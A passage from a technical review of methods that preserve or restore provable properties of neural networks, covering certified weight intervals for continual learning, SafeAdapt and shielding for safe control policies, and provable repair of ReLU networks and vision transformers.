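new centre = old centre + tanh(μ) × old radius.

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so training can change μ freely without moving the centre out of the box. The method then sets each radius to the largest value that keeps the new interval inside the old one. If the old interval runs from 1.6 to 2.4 and the new centre is 2.3, the radius can be at most 0.1. The method shrinks the radii by reducing the worst-case loss over the box, until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the accuracy at the centres. In one run, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With a fraction of 95%, its accuracy on that task's training examples could not fall below about 90.5%, whatever tasks followed.

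Later boxes lie inside earlier ones, so the worst network in a later box can't be worse than the worst in an earlier one. The paper's theorem has this inequality reversed, but the argument is sound.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested the method on ten classes split into five two-class tasks, in three standard settings. In the task setting, the network is told at test time which pair of classes it faces. In the domain setting, it gives the same kind of two-way answer on every task, such as odd or even, without knowing the task. In the class setting, it chooses among all the classes. The table shows the average accuracy on all five tasks after training on the last one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes to the old network's outputs.

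| Method | Digits, task | Digits, domain | Digits, class | CIFAR-10 photographs, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% | 64.7% |
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% | 67.3% |
| LwF | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% | 93.0% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% | 72.6% |

The strength of the guarantee differs greatly between the datasets. The guaranteed minimum was set at 80% or 90% of the accuracy at the end of each task for the digits, but only 10% of it for the photographs. A network with 90% accuracy on the photographs was therefore guaranteed only 9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Actual accuracy usually stayed well above the guarantee. On pictures of clothing, InterContiNet kept more than 90% accuracy on the first task even when the guaranteed fraction was 5%, but nothing ruled out a later collapse in accuracy.

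The method was also unstable, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute to loose interval bounds. The worst-case loss could differ from the ordinary loss by orders of magnitude, and the step sizes for the radii ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. InterContiNet also excludes batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales values using running averages from training. Later training changes those averages in ways nobody can bound beforehand.

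*HINT* (2024) uses one network to generate the weight intervals for another. Nothing strictly limits how the generating network's weights change, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do not consider *HINT*'s guarantees sound and left it out of their comparison.

The newer method differs from InterContiNet mainly in how it finds the box. InterContiNet starts with a wide box and shrinks it until it meets the accuracy requirement, but does not search for the largest box that does. The newer method searches directly for a large box around weights that already work. It also allows for sampling error, keeps several boxes, and can use stored examples or data from future tasks.

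The new search is also faster. In the timing test described earlier, the new method took 43 seconds and InterContiNet took 70. Computing the safe box took 13 seconds with the new method and 52 with InterContiNet. These times are averages over 50 runs on a small network, so they are little help in estimating how long either method would take on a large one.

### Tests on digits and photographs

For Split-MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues divided the ten handwritten digits into five tasks, each with one odd and one even digit, and drew new pairs at random for each of 100 runs. The network had two convolutional layers of eight channels each, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by one ordinary layer. The box covered all the network's weights.

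In the task setting, every method learned the new digits and kept the old ones. In the domain and class settings, average accuracy fell for every method as tasks accumulated. The new method remained competitive in both settings and retained the first task better than the others in the domain setting. InterContiNet's boxes often shrank until they left almost no room to learn.

After the first task in the class setting, the network assigned such high probability to its first two digits, whatever the image, that its weights would have had to move a long way before it gave any other answer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore added a training term that penalises confident predictions on random noise. A safe box can surround any trained network that meets the requirement, but the box's usefulness depends partly on the network's training.

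Stored data helped most in the class setting, where the tasks were hardest. There, with 15,000 stored examples, the method outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also reuses old examples. Stored data made little difference in the task setting because the boxes were already large enough.

Split-CIFAR uses ten classes of small colour photographs and a larger network, ResNet18. The researchers trained the whole network on the first task but only the final classifier after that, so the certificates cover only the classifier. The paper describes the classifier as a single linear layer in one place and as a multi-layer network in another. The main text describes the tasks as five random pairs of classes, but the appendix lists four hand-picked pairs of an animal and a vehicle, such as cat and truck.

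In the domain setting, the new method was consistently more accurate than the others over 15 runs. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved, which is normal for a worst-case bound. The class setting remained very hard for every method, although the new one preserved the first task clearly better.

### Choosing the box with the next task in mind

A large box may be wide mostly in directions that don't help with the next task. If developers have a few examples of that task, they can use this lookahead data to decide which weights should be free to change. A hospital that plans to add a new disease to its diagnostic system, for instance, might already have a few cases of it.

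Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated how important each weight was for the next task, left the most important ones free, and froze the rest. They measured importance using Fisher information, which estimates how strongly a weight affects the network's predictions, and synaptic intelligence, which adds up how much each weight contributed to reducing the error during training.

Freezing some weights allows wider intervals for the rest, because a frozen weight adds no uncertainty. In the two-weight example, freezing w₁ at 2 allows w₂ to fall almost to 2 before the score reaches zero, so the half-width of w₂'s interval can approach 1 instead of 0.438.

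The test used the second task of Split-MNIST in the class setting, with 15 runs for each entry. Without freezing, accuracy on the second task was 0.20.

| Share of weights frozen, with lookahead data | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

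The best accuracy, 0.73, may be slightly optimistic because the share that produced it was chosen after seeing the results, but neighbouring shares still reached at least 0.64. Results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.15 at the best share. Freezing too many weights left the network unable to learn the second task.

Without lookahead data, the researchers instead froze the weights that mattered most to the first task. The best accuracy, 0.39, came from freezing only 5% of the weights, but the results varied even more. Much of the benefit of lookahead data therefore seems to come from knowing what the next task needs.

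Misleading lookahead data cannot invalidate the guarantee for the old task, because the final certificate does not depend on how the researchers chose the free weights. At worst, the safe box leaves little room to fine-tune the network for the actual new task.

### Tests with language models

The experiments described as fine-tuning foundation models certify only a linear layer on top of frozen embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a piece of text. The language model's weights never change, and it generates no text.

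In the hate-speech experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used five embedding models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Voyage AI's Voyage-3. For each model, they trained a linear layer to separate hateful comments from others in the Jigsaw dataset. They then computed boxes for that layer with a requirement on macro-accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes so that the more common one does not dominate. Finally, they trained the layer on each of five other datasets while keeping its weights inside the boxes. These datasets included tweets, messages with emoji, and test sentences designed to expose a classifier's weaknesses.

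In all 25 combinations of model and dataset, the method guaranteed a non-trivial minimum accuracy on Jigsaw. Accuracy on the new dataset was sometimes slightly lower than the baseline's and otherwise matched or exceeded it. However, the baseline was a layer trained with EWC on the embeddings of one model, M2-BERT. A layer on another model's embeddings might do better because those embeddings are better, so only the M2-BERT results compare the training methods alone.

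The second experiment used the same design for sentiment analysis. The layer first learned to classify English texts as negative, neutral or positive, then trained on texts in other languages from an eight-language dataset. With embeddings from Google's Gemini, Voyage-3 and text-embedding-3-large, accuracy in the new language was close to an EWC baseline and occasionally above it. The guarantees for the original task were again non-trivial. The baseline used Voyage-3 embeddings, so the comparison is direct only for that model.

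Lookahead data also helped here. In all the hate-speech and sentiment tests, boxes chosen with it did at least as well as boxes chosen without it. With synaptic intelligence, it noticeably improved both the guarantee and the accuracy on the new task.

These results are useful for companies that filter content by training small classifiers on another company's embeddings. But a linear layer is the easiest case for interval bounds. Its inputs are fixed numbers, each weight is used only once, and each class has its own weights. The worst scores for all the classes can therefore occur in the same network, so the bounds for any single example are exact. They become loose only when averaged over examples. The experiments do not test how well the method handles changes inside a language model.

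The certificate also assumes the embeddings stay the same. If the provider replaces the embedding model with a new version, the layer receives different inputs and the old proof no longer applies.

### Why early layers become almost frozen

In a deep network, an interval from an early layer can widen at every later layer. Suppose each unit receives ten values from the previous layer through weights of size 0.3, and each value is uncertain by 0.01. Interval arithmetic adds the uncertainties as if all the errors pushed in the same direction, so the unit's value is uncertain by 10 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The uncertainty triples in each layer and grows from 0.01 to 2.43 after five layers.

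In a real network, some weights are positive and others negative, so many of these effects partly cancel. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it does not record that the uncertainties have a common source. For the same reason, the earlier calculation of 2h − h widened the range of h from 1.6–2.4 to 0.8–3.2. Repeating it in the next layers gives −1.6 to 5.6, although h has not changed.

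Uncertainty in the last layer's weights passes through no further layers. In the example with ten inputs, the values in the early layer would need to be 243 times more precise than those five layers later to cause the same uncertainty at the output. A search for the largest box is therefore likely to give the late layers wide intervals and the early layers very narrow ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of sufficiently deep networks to end up with little or no room for later learning.

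The paper states that the method can accommodate arbitrarily large foundation models because it works from any trained weights. The procedure can be applied to a model of any size, but a valid box for a large model may be too narrow for the model to learn anything within it. The paper's two experiments with large networks avoided this problem by freezing everything except the final classifier. Training only the classifier may not be enough for a task that requires new features in the early layers.

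Tighter bounds would allow the weights in the early layers to vary more. Anisimov and colleagues point out that methods such as CROWN could replace interval arithmetic, though they require more computation. CROWN bounds each value by linear functions of earlier ones, so it can reduce 2h − h to h when both terms come from the same unit. When the weights vary as well as the values, however, the method has to bound their products, which are not linear.

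## Safe control policies: certified weights or a guard on actions

A certified box can also protect a control policy, a network that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Being safe on average is rarely enough for such a policy, because one wrong action can cause a crash. To keep the policy safe through retraining, developers can either restrict the weights so that the network keeps choosing safe actions, or let the weights change freely and block unsafe actions before they take effect.

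Frozen Lake, a standard test environment, allows a direct comparison. An agent moves up, down, left or right across a grid and tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Here are two small lakes with a start S, a goal G and holes H:

```
old lake      new lake
S . .         S H .
. H .         . . .
. . G         . . G
```

A policy trained on the old lake might go right, right, down, down. On the new lake, its first step lands in a hole, so it needs retraining. If it then learns to go down, right, right, down, its second step will land in the hole when it returns to the old lake.

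### Listing the unsafe actions

SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, prevents this by restricting the weights. It starts from a labelling function U(s, a), which equals 1 if action a in state s can lead to an unsafe state on the next step, and 0 otherwise. A state is safety-critical if it has at least one unsafe action. The old lake has four such states, the squares next to the hole. Each has one unsafe action and three safe ones, since walking into the edge of the grid leaves the agent where it is.

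The certified boxes for classifiers relied on a fixed set of examples. A policy, however, influences which states it visits, so retraining also changes which states matter. Anisimov and colleagues therefore require the policy to choose a safe action in every safety-critical state, including those the current policy never reaches but a retrained one might.

### Why a high enough probability forces a safe choice

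The network scores each action, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The agent takes the most probable action (greedy choice). The property to preserve is that this action is safe in every safety-critical state. As with accuracy, the search for a box replaces this property with a smoother quantity, the total probability of the safe actions.

Suppose a state has M safe actions, and their total probability is more than M/(1 + M).

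1. Their average probability is more than 1/(1 + M), so at least one safe action has more than 1/(1 + M).
2. The unsafe actions together have less than 1 − M/(1 + M) = 1/(1 + M), so each of them has less than 1/(1 + M).
3. The most probable action is therefore safe.

If the number of safe actions varies between states, SafeAdapt uses the largest number, M, for all of them, which gives the strictest threshold. On the old lake, M = 3, so the safe actions together must have more than three quarters of the probability.

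Some safe policies fall short of the threshold. If one safe action has a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each, the greedy choice is safe, although the safe total of 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.5. Below the threshold, the safe total can also rise while the greedy choice becomes unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, two safe actions and one unsafe action have probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action is now the most probable. Training that only encouraged a higher safe total could therefore make the policy less safe.

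If a policy's probabilities are too evenly spread across actions to qualify, the method can divide all the scores by a small number called the temperature. This makes the probabilities more extreme without changing which action is most likely.

SafeAdapt then computes a certified box in which the safe total stays above the threshold in every safety-critical state. It clips the weights to this box while retraining the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every policy produced during retraining makes safe greedy choices on the old lake.

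### Results on small grids

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO retraining and with the penalty method EWC. They also used Poisoned Apple, a grid in which the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. In both environments, the hazards change position between the old task and the new one. The table gives averages over 10 runs after retraining.

| Environment and method | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: share of safe runs | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
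|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The 0.88 for ordinary retraining matches one wrong square out of eight, but nine of the ten policies fell into a hole on the old lake, so the wrong square must usually have been on their route. In Poisoned Apple, the unsafe choices lay off the route and no policy ate a poisoned apple on the old task, so watching the agent play would not have revealed them.

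SafeAdapt preserves safety but not performance on the old task. The Poisoned Apple policy's reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 after retraining with SafeAdapt, the same as with ordinary retraining. The certificate only forbids unsafe actions, so an agent that kept walking into the edge of the grid would also satisfy it.

On three further lakes, from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 squares, ordinary retraining left a safe choice in about half of the critical states. EWC left one in 67% to 79% of them, and SafeAdapt in all of them. All three methods mastered the new task on every lake, except SafeAdapt on the largest, where its average reward fell to 0.88. The paper reports ten runs, but this average and its standard deviation of 0.33 fit seven successes in eight. The drop may come from a single failed run, which would be weak evidence that larger grids leave too little room to learn.

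### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only the old task's hazards. The new lake has a hole to the right of the start, but every action from the start was safe on the old lake, so the start square is not on the list. Only the reward discourages the retrained policy from stepping into the new hole.

Avoiding old hazards can also restrict or even block the new task. If the network's input does not show which lake the agent is on, the certificate forbids stepping right from the middle-left square on both lakes. The agent can still go down, down, right, right. But if the new lake had a second hole at the bottom left, the only route to the goal would cross the centre square, and no policy in the box could take it. The Frozen Lake experiments included a task indicator in the input, which lets the network act differently on each lake.

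The method also needs a finite list of states. A 5 × 5 grid with ten apples, each either eaten or not, has up to 25 × 1,024 = 25,600 states. A program can generate this list from a simple rule, but it can't list every possible camera image. Interval bounds could in principle cover whole regions of inputs as well as weights, but the bounds would then be looser.

The safety guarantee also depends on the agent choosing greedily, meaning that it always takes the most probable action. With a threshold of three quarters, unsafe actions can have almost a quarter of the probability, and without the temperature adjustment they can have more. An agent that samples actions from these probabilities can still fall into a hole. PPO explores this way during training, so the certificate would not make exploration on the old lake safe.

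Finally, the labels have to be correct, and they cover only the next step. Suppose the ice is slippery, so a move may instead carry the agent to either side of its intended direction. On a square with one hole below it and another to its left, every action could end in a hole. SafeAdapt assumes each safety-critical state has a safe action, so it can't handle this lake. The agent should avoid that square, but one-step labels don't mark moves into it as unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, which accounts for later steps.

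### Shielding

A shield is a separate program that restricts the agent's actions while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield beforehand from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment can respond with any outcome the model allows.

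The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual computation, which works backwards from the set of unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent outside the final set. On the slippery lake, the first round adds the square between the two holes, so the shield blocks any move that might carry the agent there.

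Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 94 litres, the tank could reach 100 before the valve can close again. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. The shield doesn't require a model of the heater's energy use, which the agent is trying to learn.

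A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or check the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the first approach in a grid world with lava, where a mask hides the unsafe actions at every step of training.

The proof that the shield works does not depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so it stays valid after retraining with any algorithm or data. If the new task has different hazards, the developer needs a new shield but still doesn't have to verify the network.

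Instead of certifying the weights, a developer with SafeAdapt's labels could add a guard that blocks the labelled actions. This would give the same one-step safety, leave the weights unconstrained and work even when the agent chooses actions at random. Certified weights are more useful if the labels come from a simulator and are unavailable when the agent acts, or if someone might copy the network without its guard.

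### A guard inside the network

A developer can also build the guard into the network. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) divides a network into a large backbone, which computes a list of intermediate values, and a linear output layer. A step between the two clips each intermediate value to a permitted range.

In the toy network, y is at least −3 as long as h₂ is at most 3. Cheng and Yan's method would have to check this limit on h₂ after each update, whereas clipping enforces it whatever the first-layer weights are.

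The permitted ranges can also depend on the input through two simple auxiliary functions, so a specification can apply only to certain inputs. Verification covers these functions and the output layer, so the amount of computation it needs hardly depends on the backbone. Francobaldi and Lombardi did not test later fine-tuning, but it follows from the design that a developer who freezes the verified parts can retrain the backbone in any way and keep the property.

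The tests of SMLE included forecasts in which consecutive values must not differ too much, and classifiers that must never assign certain pairs of labels together. Every SMLE model obtained a full guarantee, usually with accuracy close to that of the alternatives. Correcting only the training data left violations on more than half of the test examples in the worst cases. Correcting each output afterwards gave the same guarantee as SMLE, but it made the network about 8,000 times slower on the hardest classification tasks, while SMLE made it about twice as slow. The guarantees do not fully account for rounding errors.

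### Objections to guards

Anisimov and colleagues object that a guard may hide that a policy no longer acts safely on its own. Alshiekh and colleagues describe how this can happen. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the training algorithm may credit the resulting reward to the action the agent originally chose, which gives the agent no incentive to avoid it. Penalizing the original action instead makes the agent less likely to choose it, but the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on in either case.

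This is acceptable for a developer who never removes the guard, because the proof covers the guard and the policy together. The developer can also measure forgetting by counting how often the guard intervenes, or by running the policy without the guard in simulation. But if the guard is likely to fail or be missing, the policy has to be safe on its own.

Shields also depend on their model of the environment. If the model labels a dangerous state as safe, the shield will let the agent enter it. The model can be much simpler than the environment, since it only needs to describe what matters for safety. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

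A shield can sometimes use a simulator instead of a handwritten model. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Their shield used only the game emulator to search a limited number of steps ahead, and it made the agents safer overall. However, a limited search can miss dangers further ahead, and few real environments have an exact emulator.

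A guard also needs a rule that a program can check. As the review points out, a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. Certified weights have the same limitation, because SafeAdapt also needs a program that labels unsafe actions.

### Updating the environment model and its proof together

When the environment changes, the guard's model may become wrong, and the proof about that model then no longer guarantees safety. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses this with verification-preserving model updates, which turn a model and its safety proof into a changed model with its own safety proof. The model includes the equations of motion and the limits on the controller, so an update can change both.

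A train that must stop before a certain point shows how this works. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use this condition for safety:

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e,

where x is the train's position, v its speed, B its braking rate and e the point it must not pass. The second term is the braking distance. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the condition will still hold at its next decision.

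Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second and can brake at 1 m/s². If it accelerated at 0.5 m/s² for one second, it would travel 20.25 metres and then need another 210.1 metres to stop, so the controller permits this only if at least 230.4 metres remain. If wet rails reduce the braking rate to 0.8 m/s², the required distance rises to 282.9 metres. The proof works for any positive braking rate B, so replacing B with 0.8 throughout the model and the proof gives a valid proof for wet rails.

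Fulton and Platzer's simplest update makes this kind of replacement. A second update adds an error term to the equations of motion and makes the controller correspondingly more cautious. A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and requires the vehicle to keep its distance from the whole circle. The new proofs run in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

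If developers do not know which model of the environment is right, they can prepare several. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards any model that its observations contradict. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe as long as one of the original models is accurate and some action is always safe under all the remaining models. They tested this on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the car's acceleration. The agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method that relied on a single model. Fulton and Platzer had translated the simulation's safety checks into Python by hand, so the proof did not cover the code that ran.

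Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with a single proof that covers a range of unknown values. If the train's braking rate is known only to be at least 0.8 m/s², the shield requires 282.9 metres in the example above. If measurements raise this lower limit to 0.95 m/s², the requirement falls to 241.4 metres without a new proof. Measurements are noisy, so the guarantee allows a small chance of failure, such as one in a million. The agent also may not choose favourable measurements after seeing their values, because the calculated chance of failure would then be too low.

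## Edits that are guaranteed to fix a stated fault

Certified boxes and guards protect a property that the network already has. If the network violates its specification, it needs a provable edit, which is a weight change with a proof that the new network meets the specification.

Most methods guarantee that the fault is fixed, but not that all other correct behaviour is preserved. They keep the weight change small to try to limit other damage, which is then measured as drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the repair.

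*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a repair that fixes the stated fault but also changes outputs that had nothing wrong with them. The network has one input, and its output is 0.25 for the input −1.5 and −0.25 for the input −0.5. The repair has to bring both outputs between −0.1 and 0.1. It changes one weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output's offset from −0.5 to −0.2, which gives 0.1 and −0.1. But the offset applies to every input. For positive inputs, the unit with the changed weight is off, so the edit raises all their outputs by 0.3.

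Fu (2024), in *Neural network editing*, makes the same point about weight changes in general, which can alter the network's function everywhere.

### Separating the two roles of a weight

In a ReLU network, a weight affects both the value a unit passes on and which inputs turn the unit on. As the weight changes, the output for a fixed input changes linearly until some unit switches on or off, and then the slope changes. This makes finding a repair NP-hard, even within a single layer.

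*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids the problem with a decoupled network, which holds two copies of the weights. The activation channel runs the input through the old weights and records which units are on. The value channel computes the output, using that record rather than its units' own inputs to determine which units are on. As long as both channels have the same weights, the decoupled network computes exactly what the original did.

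The repair changes one layer of the value channel. For any given input, the on/off states and all the other layers then stay fixed, so the output depends linearly on the changes:

new output = old output + JΔ

Here Δ is the list of weight changes, and J contains each change's effect on the output for that input. A requirement such as "the score for squirrel is higher than the score for sea lion" becomes a linear inequality in Δ. A linear program can find the smallest Δ that satisfies the inequalities for all the listed inputs. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value channel can fix all the faults.

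The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. The value channel replaces the function with its tangent at the point computed by the activation channel.

### A repair by hand

In an earlier example, an update to the toy network changed the second hidden unit to h₂ = ReLU(1.1x₁ − x₂). The output y = h₁ − h₂ should never be negative, but at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 it became −0.2. Let the repair add c to the weight 1.1 and d to the weight −1 in the value channel. Wherever both hidden units are on,

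y = (x₁ + x₂) − (1.1 + c)x₁ − (−1 + d)x₂ = (−0.1 − c)x₁ + (2 − d)x₂.

At the faulty point this is −0.2 − 2c, so c must be at most −0.1. The smallest repair is c = −0.1 and d = 0.

Suppose the update was meant to lower the output at x₁ = x₂ = 1 from 2 to 1.9, and the developer wants to keep the new value. This adds the constraint c + d = 0, so the smallest repair becomes c = −0.1 and d = 0.1, which doubles the total change. If the developer also protects the current output of 1.8 at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, then 2c + d must be 0. The two equations force c and d to be zero, so the program has no solution. It has one again if the developer allows the protected outputs to move by 0.05. Setting c = −0.1 and d = 0.15 then makes both outputs 1.85.

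### From listed points to whole regions

A ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions. Within each region, the same units are on and the output is a linear function of the input. Editing the value channel does not move the boundaries of these regions. A linear function on a region with flat sides is smallest and largest at corners, so a constraint that holds at the corners holds throughout the region.

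In the toy network, the line x₂ = 1.1x₁ cuts the square of inputs in two. The part where h₂ is on has four corners and the other part has three, so seven constraints, one per corner, cover every input in the square. The repair c = −0.1, d = 0 satisfies them all, since y is 2x₂ in one part and x₁ + x₂ in the other.

Two corners count twice because they belong to both parts. The repaired output can jump at the boundary between the parts, unlike the output of an ordinary ReLU network, which is continuous. Near x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1.1, for example, it is 2.2 on one side and 2.1 on the other.

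The number of regions can grow exponentially, and Sotoudeh and Thakur could list them only along lines and on two-dimensional planes.

### What the repairs cost in accuracy and time

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired three networks. SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, had to recognise 752 photographs that such networks commonly misclassify. A digit classifier with 88,010 weights had to correctly classify every point on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it. An aircraft network with 13,350 weights had to satisfy a safety rule on ten planes through its five-dimensional input space.

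| Network and points in the program | Method | Drawdown (percentage points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, 752 | Provable repair, best layer | 5.3 | 8 min |
| | Fine-tuning, two settings | 15.4 and 13.4 | 82 and 153 min |
| Digits, 16,024 | Provable repair, layer 2 | 2.4 | 11 min |
| | Provable repair, layer 3 | 5.9 | 18 s |
| | Fine-tuning, two settings | 31.4 and 3.2 | 3 s and 2 s |
| Aircraft, over 150,000 | Provable repair, last layer | 0 | 21 s |
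| | Fine-tuning | 11.9 | stopped after 78 min |

The SqueezeNet comparison slightly favors provable repair, because the best layer was known only after measuring the drawdown of each one. Trying all ten layers took over four hours. The program proved that no repair existed for two of them and ran out of time on a third.

On the digits, the better fine-tuning run was fast, had low drawdown and improved accuracy on other foggy digits by 60 points, compared with 43 and 46 for the provable repairs. But it could not guarantee anything about the points between its samples, and fine-tuning with the other setting did great damage.

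The aircraft repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations outside the ten planes. The proof covers only those planes, and the network still breaks the safety rule in the other 290 cases.

### Repairing an ordinary network

A decoupled network has to run both channels, but Tao and colleagues keep the original architecture by adding constraints that fix whether each ReLU is on or off at the repaired points. In the toy repair, h₂ has to stay on at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, so 2(1.1 + c) must be at least 0, and c = −0.1 makes it 2. The method can change the weights of one layer and the offsets of that layer and all later ones. The added constraints rule out some valid repairs, so an infeasible program no longer proves that no valid repair exists.

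This method needs the corners of every region it repairs, but a box around a digit image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, far too many to list. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur replace the corners with bounds that depend on the unknown new weights. For example, if h lies between 0 and 2 and w is an unknown weight, the lowest value of wh is the smaller of 0 and 2w. Their tool, PREPARED, introduces a variable v with v ≤ 0 and v ≤ 2w, so v is a lower bound on wh for every w. Both conditions are linear, so they fit into a linear program.

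The earlier gradient-descent example left the toy network with y = h₁ − 2.75h₂, whose lowest value, −3.5, is below the limit of −3. Since h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is between 0 and 2, the bound requires 2w ≥ −3, where w is the weight on h₂. The edit therefore moves w from −2.75 to −1.5. Loose bounds make edits larger than necessary. Here, moving w to −2.5 would have been enough, but the bound ignores how h₁ and h₂ are related.

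PREPARED can change the weights of only one layer, plus the offsets of later layers, because multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown bound would make the program nonlinear. On problems from the 2022 verification competition, it fixed all 423 cases in which a network violated a single property, each within 45 seconds. The better of two alternatives, which fine-tuned the network until it passed verification, fixed 185. These benchmarks include no data for measuring accuracy, so the edits' other effects are unknown.

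In a test on an image classifier with 17.2 million weights, edits made its classifications of 50 foggy photographs provably robust to tiny pixel changes, but its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.3%. The share of ordinary test images with a robustness proof also fell, from 75.8% to 71.5%, so some properties that were provable before the edits no longer were.

### Repairing properties of pairs of inputs

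Some specifications compare a network's outputs on two inputs. A network is globally robust if every permitted change to any input in a region moves the output by at most ε. Fairness can take this form, for instance by requiring that changing only an applicant's age barely affects their credit score.

*REGLO*, by Fu, Wang and colleagues, limits how much a small change in input can move a network's output. If changing an input by at most 0.1 can move the output by more than 0.5, the slope must exceed 5 somewhere in between. A ReLU network has a constant slope within each linear region, so REGLO searches for regions whose slope exceeds this limit. It then computes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that brings all of them within the limit. Flattening one region can steepen another, so it repeats the search until no region exceeds the limit.

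The repair step always has a solution, because setting all the last layer's weights to zero makes the output constant. Such a network is perfectly robust but useless, so REGLO searches for the smallest change that works.

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on side effects. Where the network met the limit ε before one round of repair, it still meets the looser limit

ε + 2L‖Δθ‖‖X‖,

where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the edit, L bounds how much the earlier layers can amplify an input, and ‖X‖ is the size of the largest input. This is a real guarantee about the rest of the network, though it concerns only robustness and L can be very large.

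REGLO took about three seconds to meet the specification for a seven-input network that detects cryptojacking, the secret use of website visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, while a method that trains verified classifiers from scratch needed over two hours. In the credit experiment, the effect of age was supposed to stay within 0.01, but after the repair the verifier could prove only a limit of 0.29, and an attack found a difference of 0.028. REGLO had repaired 30 randomly chosen areas in this test, so the full guarantee did not apply. Accuracy fell by one percentage point when the repair covered all ages, and from 76.6% to 69.3% when it covered ages 25 to 54.

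*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also repairs unfair decisions, using interval bounds to cover a whole set of inputs around each case.

### Reaching transformers

Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, repair image classifiers by editing only the last layer, which is linear. The obstacle is the number of constraints. With 1,000 classes, the correct class's score must exceed 999 others for each repaired image, so 700 images produce about 700,000 constraints. The standard program took almost eight hours at this size and ran out of memory on larger problems.

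Their version changes only the scores of classes that appear in the repair set. Because the other scores stay fixed, one constraint can require the correct class's score to exceed the highest of them. For 700 images from 14 classes, this leaves about 10,000 constraints, and the program took 261 seconds. On a larger task, it repaired 10,000 images in 52 minutes with a drawdown of 0.02 points.

The same kind of edit on ResNet152, an older type of image network, also fixed every listed image but lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The guarantee was the same in both cases, so the low drawdown was a property of these transformers. Nawas and colleagues leave its cause to future work.

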